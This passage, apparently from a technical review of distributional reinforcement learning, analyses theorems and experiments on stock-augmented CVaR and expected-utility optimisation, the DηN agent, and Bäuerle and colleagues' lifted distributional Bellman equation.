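Ávila Pires and colleagues use the exception to show that distributional methods with a stock can optimise more criteria than classic ones. This is formally correct but makes little practical difference, because the classic method also finds an optimal policy here. It can maximise the probability of a nonnegative total, which is an expected utility, and this yields a policy that is certain to avoid negative totals whenever one exists. If none exists, all policies are tied under the exceptional criterion.

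### CVaR to within a chosen error

CVaR fails as $K$, but the agent can still optimise it by minimising the expected shortfall for each stock and then searching for the best starting stock. Theorem 16 restates Bäuerle and Ott's reduction for rewards:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \max_s \Big\{ -s + \frac{1}{1-\tau} \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\min(s+G, 0) \Big\},$$

where CVaR is now the mean of the lowest returns.

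Theorem 17 gives an approximation method based on this. The agent first finds a policy whose expected shortfall is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible at every stock. It then evaluates the bracket for this policy on a grid of starting stocks with spacing $\varepsilon$ and picks the best stock. According to the theorem, the resulting CVaR is within $4\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

The first tolerance has to be tighter than that, because the bracket divides the shortfall by $1-\tau$. For example, suppose one option pays 0 for certain and another loses $\varepsilon/(1-\tau)$ with probability $1-\tau$ and otherwise pays 0. Their expected shortfalls differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for any stock, but their CVaRs differ by $\varepsilon/(1-\tau)$, which is $20\varepsilon$ at $\tau = 0.95$. The agent should therefore solve the shortfall problem to within $(1-\tau)\varepsilon$.

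With this change the bound is correct, and even slightly loose. Let $h(s)$ be the bracket under the best policy for each stock and $\bar h(s)$ the bracket under the computed policy, so that $\bar h \ge h - \varepsilon$. As in the earlier grid search over thresholds, $h$ at the grid point just above the best stock is within one grid spacing of its maximum, so $\bar h$ at that point is within $2\varepsilon$ of that maximum. The agent picks a grid point where $\bar h$ is at least as high, and by the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula the policy's true CVaR from the chosen point is at least $\bar h$. The total error is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$.

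The tighter tolerance requires few extra updates because the error shrinks geometrically. In the example with costs of up to 10 and $\beta = 0.9$, the bound on the greedy policy's error falls below 0.1 after 73 updates and below 0.005, the tolerance needed at $\tau = 0.95$, after 101.

Ávila Pires and colleagues leave the range of the grid to be chosen case by case, since they assume only that rewards have bounded means.

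They also treat a risk-seeking version, which uses the mean over the best share of outcomes. This can suit a search for new algorithms, where poor attempts do no harm and one exceptional result is valuable. The method doesn't carry over to this version as directly as they claim in Theorem 19. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for the upper tail is a minimum over $s$, while the agent maximises over policies, so one can't simply swap the order of the two steps.

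The problem appears even in a single decision between two actions. One pays 1 for certain, and the other pays 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Both have a mean of 1 over the best half of outcomes. An agent that takes the first action with probability 1/3 and the second otherwise raises this mean to 4/3, which matches the exchanged formula. The formula is therefore right if the agent may randomise, but a greedy policy that picks one action attains only 1. The risk-averse version has no such gap because, for costs, both steps are minimisations.

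### The same objective as an ordinary reward

Theorem 20 shows that for expected utilities the agent does not need distributions at all. If $f$ passes the scaling test with some $\alpha$, the agent can maximise an ordinary expected sum of rewards on the pairs $(x,s)$, with discount factor $\alpha$ and the reward

$$\tilde r = \alpha f(s') - f(s) + (1-\alpha) f(0).$$

For an infinite horizon, $f$ must also be Lipschitz, and for a finite one the new rewards must have bounded means. The formula is simpler than it looks. Since $\beta s' = s + r$, the scaling condition turns it into

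$$\tilde r = f(s + r) - f(s),$$

which is the amount by which the step's reward raises the utility of the running total. When the agent adds up these rewards with discount factor $\alpha$, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is $f(s+G) - f(s)$. The second term does not depend on the policy.

For the expected shortfall, $f(x) = \min(x,0)$ and $\alpha = \beta$. Substituting $r = -C$ gives

$$\tilde r = \min(s - C, 0) - \min(s, 0) = -\big[(C-s)^+ - s^-\big].$$

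The square bracket is the per-step cost of Muni and colleagues.

With $f(x) = -\lvert x \rvert$ the reward is $\lvert s \rvert - \lvert s + r \rvert$, which is the distance the agent moves towards its target. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had built such a reward in 2011 to model how animals regulate hunger and other needs. The theorem's converse is that no reward of this kind can reproduce a criterion that is not an expected utility or that fails the scaling test.

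Over an infinite discounted horizon, the classic method with these rewards therefore covers every criterion for which Theorem 6 gives a guarantee. Stored distributions are still useful for checking a finished policy under other criteria. If the agent has several policies, it can also pick the one with the highest $K$ at each pair, and the combined policy is at least as good under $K$ as any of them.

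### The learning agent and its tests

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep reinforcement learning agent called DηN (pronounced "din"). It extends QR-DQN, whose neural network predicts quantiles of the return for each action. DηN's network also takes the stock as an input, and the agent picks the action with the highest average of $f(s+G)$ over the predicted quantiles.

The first tests used grids of 16 cells. In one of them, one corner gave a reward of 2 and another a reward of −1, and the agent had to produce a given total with $f(x) = -\lvert x \rvert$ and $\beta = 0.997$. The same trained agent handled every target with only a change in its starting stock. It averaged 6.95 for a target of 7, 3.00 for 3 and −7.87 for −8. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a single rewarding cell, the agent hit targets of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 by waiting until discounting had reduced the reward to the right size.

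A third grid tests CVaR. A safe corner gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 3 but lies behind cells that give −2 half the time. As the tail mass grew, the agent went to the risky corner more often, as it should. But the risk is very small. By the shortest routes, the risky corner returns 2.98 or 0.988 and the safe one returns 0.994, so avoiding the risky corner gains an optimal agent only 0.006 in the bad case.

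The agent also ended some runs with a return of 0, which is never optimal. Estimation errors had made all actions look equally good, so it moved at random. Dividing a negative stock by $\beta$ at every step then made the stock so low that no reward could matter.

Another grid uses two stocks, one for time and one for reward. The agent had to finish quickly but collect a minimum reward first. For a minimum of 1, it took 11.6 steps on average, although 8 steps are enough. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that small errors in the predicted shortfall matter too much because the criterion multiplies the shortfall by 50. A weight of 500 made the agent even more cautious, which supports their explanation.

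The largest test uses the Atari game Pong. The agent must reach a chosen discounted score difference instead of winning by as much as possible. The results are averages over 12 training runs.

| Target | Average result | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

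The target of 4 was the only one the agent missed by a wide margin, probably because its training data contained too few such scores. The games lasted 25 seconds instead of the usual half-hour. After 25 seconds, a point changes the discounted total by only 0.32, and after a minute by only 0.07, so later play would hardly affect the criterion.

Ávila Pires and colleagues got these results only when they relabelled the training data. The game does not depend on the stock, so the agent can replay a recorded sequence as if it had begun with any other stock. Muni and colleagues use the same fact to update all thresholds after each step.

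The tests show that a neural network can learn one policy for many targets, but not that predicting distributions helps, because they include no comparison with an agent that learns from the rewards of Theorem 20. The Pong test doesn't cover risk aversion, because the researchers switched off the game's random repetition of actions to make the returns deterministic.

### Open questions

Ávila Pires and colleagues ask whether an optimal return distribution always exists over an infinite horizon when $K$ meets all three conditions. If it does, their error bounds simplify, because $D$ can be the distance from the first guess to that one distribution.

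Their own theorems seem to settle this for the finite action sets that they assume. Under the three conditions, $K$ ranks distributions like an expected utility with a Lipschitz $f$. By Theorem 20, the problem then reduces to an ordinary discounted one with bounded expected reward per step. With finitely many actions, the maximum in its Bellman equation always exists, so there is an optimal policy, and its return distribution is optimal.

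Ávila Pires and colleagues also leave open whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary. Their counterexample uses a discontinuous $f$. They conjecture that some form of uniform continuity is needed, and that bounds that hold for all stocks at once require Lipschitz continuity. The squared distance is continuous but not Lipschitz. If all rewards are 0 and the agent starts from a guess of 1, the stored return after $n$ updates is $\beta^n$, and the squared total is off by $2s\beta^n + \beta^{2n}$. This error goes to 0 for each stock $s$, but not uniformly over all stocks. They could not turn this into a case where value iteration fails.

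With bounded rewards and a bounded first guess, value iteration still converges from any given starting stock. After $n$ updates, the error at stock $s$ is at most a constant times $\beta^n(1 + \lvert s \rvert)$. During a run, $\lvert s \rvert$ can grow like $\beta^{-k}$ after $k$ steps, but by the scaling test an error at step $k$ contributes only $\beta^{2k}$ times its size to the error at the start. The errors along the run therefore sum to at most a multiple of $\beta^n$, and the greedy policies approach the optimum. So Lipschitz continuity is not necessary for convergence from a given stock, although the bound gets worse as the starting stock moves away from 0.

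The theory allows penalties for violating a constraint, but it has no counterpart yet to constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one quantity subject to a strict limit on another. DηN also assumes that, in each pair, some single action is best. This is true for expected utilities, but other criteria may require the agent to randomise.

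## Dynamic programming with distributions as states

The recursion of Ávila Pires and colleagues chooses an action for each pair of state and stock separately, so it needs conditions on the criterion. If the criterion is not indifferent to mixtures, the actions that are best for each pair separately may not form the best plan. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2025) lets the agent choose actions for all pairs together. Over a finite horizon, this method can minimise CVaR without a search over thresholds. It also covers goals that are not risk measures, such as giving the return a prescribed distribution.

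### The lifted problem

Imagine a large number of runs of the same MDP side by side. After some steps, each run is in a state $x$ and has accumulated a cost $y$. Let $F(x,y)$ be the share of runs at each pair, which is also the joint distribution of the current state and the accumulated cost. Bäuerle and colleagues treat $F$ as the state of a new problem, the lifted MDP. An action in this problem is a whole decision rule $\pi$, which gives the probability $\pi(a \mid x,y)$ of each action $a$ at every pair. If $p(x',c \mid x,a)$ is the probability of moving to $x'$ at a cost of $c$, the next distribution is

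$$(T^\pi F)(x',y') = \sum_{x,y,a} F(x,y)\,\pi(a \mid x,y)\; p(x',\, y'-y \mid x,a).$$

(Bäuerle and colleagues use rewards, and their state and action determine the reward, so only one value of $c$ is possible.)

A single run is still random, but $F$ and $\pi$ determine the shares exactly, so the lifted problem is deterministic. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar construction for large populations of agents, where $F$ is the actual share of agents in each state. It traces the idea to early work on MDPs.

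The agent wants to maximise $H(F)$ for the final distribution $F$, where $H$ is a function that gives every distribution a number. Let $J_n(F)$ be the highest value it can reach from $F$ with $n$ steps left. Then

$$J_{n+1}(F) = \max_\pi J_n(T^\pi F), \qquad J_0(F) = H(F).$$

This backward pass yields a best rule for every distribution. The agent then works forwards from the actual initial distribution, repeatedly looking up the best rule and computing the next distribution. This produces a fixed list of rules, which the agent can follow knowing only the time, its state and its accumulated cost.

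### Why the criterion needs no special structure

The recursion holds because the best list of rules consists of a best first rule and the best continuation after it. In the lifted problem, each rule leads to only one next state, so no averaging is needed, and $H$ is applied only at the end. The Bellman equation for expected cost has to average over the possible next states, so its proof also needs the tower property and monotonicity. Discounting causes no difficulty, because the agent knows the time and can multiply each cost by the right power of $\beta$ before adding it.

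The agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the history, but this needs a proof. Given any history-dependent policy, let $\pi_n(a \mid x,y)$ be the probability that it takes action $a$ at time $n$, given the pair $(x,y)$. Bäuerle and colleagues show by induction that the rules $\pi_n$ produce the same distribution $F$ as the original policy at every step.

For example, suppose a policy takes one action after costs of 3 and then 1, and another after costs of 1 and then 3. If the two histories are equally likely and lead to the same state, the replacement rule chooses between the two actions with equal probability whenever the accumulated cost in that state is 4. Individual runs may turn out differently, but the share of runs with each outcome stays the same, and $H$ depends only on those shares.

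### The two-step example

The agent has no choice at the first step. After that step, half the runs have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 4. Let $H$ be minus the CVaR at level 0.5. At the second step, the recursion compares decision rules on this distribution. The deterministic rules are the four policies from the first section, and the recursion finds the best of them without using a threshold. Its CVaR is 5.6. At level 0.55, the same comparison finds the lowest CVaR, 5.78, while an ordinary bisection and Moghimi and Ku's alternating search can both get stuck at "always safe".

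The recursion also has to solve the second step for every other distribution. The table shows the best rule at level 0.5 for different shares of runs with a first cost of 4.

| Share with a first cost of 4 | Best rule | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | safe after 0, risky after 4 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | safe after 0, risky after 4 | 5.6 |
| 0.75 | always safe | 6.0 |

The optimal action after a cost of 4 changes when the share of runs that begin with that cost reaches 0.625. An agent that has just incurred the cost should take the risky action if half of all runs begin that way, but the safe action if three quarters do, although it faces the same choice in both cases. With a share of 0.75, the worst half of all runs contains only two thirds of the runs that began with a 4. The risky action costs 2.4 on average over the worst two thirds of its outcomes, more than the safe action's 2.

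In the 2011 method, the starting threshold contains this information about the other runs. Here the distribution contains it, so the outer search is unnecessary. The remaining decision rules are still optimal for the rest of the lifted problem, as Bellman's principle requires. But they depend on scenarios that can no longer happen, and Shapiro's definition of time consistency does not allow that dependence.

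### When an optimal rule exists and when it must randomise

Theorem 2.3 (Theorem 2.1 in the journal version) requires $H$ to be upper semicontinuous, meaning it can jump up at a limit point but not down. A best rule then exists at every step, and the resulting list of rules is optimal among all history-dependent policies. In the proof, $T^\pi F$ varies continuously with $F$ and $\pi$, and the randomised rules form a compact set, on which an upper semicontinuous function attains its maximum. Each $J_n$ is upper semicontinuous because the one before it is. Minus CVaR is continuous in this setting, and minus VaR is upper semicontinuous but not continuous.

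Bäuerle and Ott's conditions hold automatically in finite models, but upper semicontinuity does not, because the agent can choose any probability for each action. Suppose the agent in the two-step example wants the lowest expected cost, subject to the total exceeding 6 in at most 5% of runs. One can write this as an $H$ equal to minus the expected cost if the limit holds, and to −100 otherwise. If the agent takes the risky action with probability $q_0$ after a cost of 0 and $q_4$ after a cost of 4, then

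$$P(\text{total} > 6) = 0.1\,(q_0 + q_4), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{total}] = 4 - 0.2\,(q_0 + q_4).$$

The best choice is $q_0 + q_4 = 0.5$, with an expected cost of 3.9. If the limit were "less than 5%", the agent could get as close to 3.9 as it liked but never reach it, because $H$ would jump down to −100 there.

The agent must also randomise to reach 3.9. Of the four deterministic policies, only "always safe" respects the limit, and it costs 4.

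Randomising is unnecessary when $H$ is convex in the distribution. With the other rules fixed, the final distribution is linear in the action probabilities of any one rule, so by convexity a mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it. The condition holds for every expected utility, and also for minus CVaR, because CVaR is concave in the distribution.

Matching a target distribution, by contrast, can require the agent to randomize its actions. Bäuerle and Vasileiadis (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind*, give the example of a point on a circle. The agent turns the point by an angle of its choice, and normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$ turns it further. A fixed angle only shifts the distribution of the noise, so the agent has to draw the angle at random to produce any other shape.

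The agent can compute the right distribution for the angle from Fourier coefficients, which describe a distribution on the circle by its component at each frequency $k$. The noise multiplies the $k$-th coefficient by $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$, so the agent has to divide the target's coefficient by this factor and correct for the starting position. If the result is larger than 1 in absolute value, as it is when the target is much more concentrated than the noise, an exact match is impossible, because no probability distribution has a coefficient that large.

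### Expected cost and target probabilities

For an expected utility, $H$ is linear in $F$, and so is every $J_n$:

$$J_n(F) = \sum_{x,y} F(x,y)\, V_n(x,y).$$

The agent can then maximise separately at each pair, and the best action there does not depend on the rest of the distribution. For expected cost, the choice does not depend on the accumulated cost either, so the recursion reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

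*Yet another distributional Bellman equation* (Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz, 2026 journal version) uses the name "quantile optimisation" for the target-level criterion. Here $V_n(x,y)$ is the highest probability of success from the pair $(x,y)$, as in the target-level recursion. To minimise VaR itself, the agent can set $H$ to minus VaR and skip the search over budgets.

### Infinite horizons

With infinitely many steps, a stationary policy on the original states can fail completely. In an example of Bäuerle and colleagues, there is one state, the agent chooses $a = 0$ or $a = 1$ and receives a reward of $a/2$, and the discount factor is ½. The return is

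$$\tfrac12 a_0 + \tfrac14 a_1 + \tfrac18 a_2 + \dots,$$

so the actions are the binary digits of the return, and the agent can produce any number from 0 to 1. Suppose it maximises the probability that the return is exactly $\sqrt2/2$. The optimal sequence starts 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and never becomes periodic, because the number is irrational. Always taking the same action gives 0 or 1, and randomising in the same way at every step hits the target with probability 0.

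The agent lacks only a record of how much of the target remains. If it augments its state with the remaining target $t$, it can follow the same rule at every step, taking action 1 whenever $t \ge \tfrac12$ and updating $t$ to $2t - a$.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that an optimal history-dependent policy exists when the criterion is Lipschitz in the 1-Wasserstein distance (Theorem 4.1 in the journal version). If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant and no reward exceeds $M$ in absolute value, ignoring everything after $n$ steps changes $H$ by at most $L\beta^n M/(1-\beta)$, so the optimal finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon value. A policy assigns action probabilities to each of countably many histories, and the set of such policies is compact. The finite-horizon optimal policies therefore have limit points, and every limit point is optimal for the infinite horizon.

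CVaR satisfies the condition with $L = 1/(1-\tau)$. The theorem does not give a Bellman equation for the infinite horizon, so the agent has to solve a problem with a long finite horizon.

Bäuerle and colleagues also claim that a Markov policy in the original model can replace the optimal one, but this is not true in general. They rely on a 1966 theorem of Derman and Strauch, which guarantees a Markov policy with the same distribution of state and action at each time as the optimal policy. These distributions determine the expected return but not the distribution of the return. If the two-step example is followed by zero-cost steps forever and the discount factor is close to 1, Markov policies cannot bring the CVaR at level 0.5 much below 6, while the optimum is close to 5.6. The replacement works if the state includes the accumulated reward.

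### Steering a random walk

Bäuerle and colleagues' main application is a random walk on the states 1 to $K$. At each step, the agent sets the probabilities of moving one place up or down from each state. It minimises the sum of the 1-Wasserstein distance between the final distribution and a target and the expected cost of the moves. The cost of a move never falls over time and never exceeds 1. The criterion depends only on the distribution of the final state and an expected cost, so $F$ can leave out the accumulated cost. The agent need not randomise between actions, because each action already consists of probabilities and only their average matters.

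If every move costs 1, the lowest total cost equals the distance between the initial distribution and the target. If earlier moves cost less, the lowest total also depends on when the moves can be made. For example, with $K = 4$, two tasks can both have a distance of 1 but different total costs. Moving half the probability from state 4 to state 2 takes two steps, and the total is half the cost of a move at the first step plus half the cost of a move at the second. Moving one half from state 2 to state 1 and the other from state 4 to state 3 takes a single step, and the total is the cost of a move at the first step.

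Bäuerle and colleagues show that probability never needs to reverse direction, and that once some of it stays in a state, none needs to leave that state later. The agent can therefore work out the moves locally, by comparing the total probability on either side of each state with the target and sending over whatever is missing, up to the amount that state holds.

They tested this rule with $K = 50$ and $K = 100$, using 100 random initial distributions and bell-shaped targets of different widths centred on $K/2$. The average distance fell roughly linearly with the number of steps and was close to 0 after about $K/2$ steps, even for the narrowest target. Targets shaped like an exponential distribution starting at $K/2$ gave similar results. The agent can always reach the target in $K-1$ steps, and it needs that many if all the probability has to move from one end to the other.

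The tests show that the local rule works, but they provide little evidence about how well the lifted recursion works as a numerical method, because the rule removes the need to compute $J_n$ for every distribution.

### The price of generality

The lifted problem is enormous even when the original is small. Suppose there are ten states and ten steps, and each step costs 0 or 4. Then there are up to 110 pairs of state and accumulated cost. The threshold method handles each pair separately and needs at most 11 starting thresholds. The lifted recursion needs a value for every distribution over the 110 pairs. Even if the agent rounds all probabilities to multiples of 0.1, there are about $10^{14}$ distributions, and with two actions there are about $10^{33}$ deterministic rules to compare for each distribution. The threshold method is therefore the better choice for CVaR. The lifted recursion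 is more useful as a theory for criteria for which no smaller state is sufficient.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also use distributions, but theirs describe the future return from a single pair, while $F$ describes where all runs currently are. Their recursion yields one policy that is optimal from every starting pair, whereas the list of rules from the lifted problem is specific to one initial distribution. If the initial state is random, the best action in one state can depend on how likely the other states are.

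Bäuerle and Vasileiadis call value iteration on the lifted problem "computationally very hard" and optimise the rules directly. Their neural network takes the time, the state, the accumulated reward and a random number, and outputs an action. They simulate runs and use gradient descent to reduce

$$\int \big|\varphi^*(u) - \mathbb{E}[e^{iuR}]\big|^2\, w(u)\, du,$$

where $R$ is the total reward, $\varphi^*$ is the target's characteristic function (its Fourier transform) and $w$ is a weight. They prefer this distance to the Wasserstein distance because it is easier to differentiate. The method requires smooth rewards and dynamics.

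They prove convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement, and such a point may not be optimal. Gradient descent on CVaR would face the same problem in the two-step example. At level 0.55, an agent that starts from "always safe" would get stuck there, because giving the risky action any small probability raises the CVaR it is trying to minimize.
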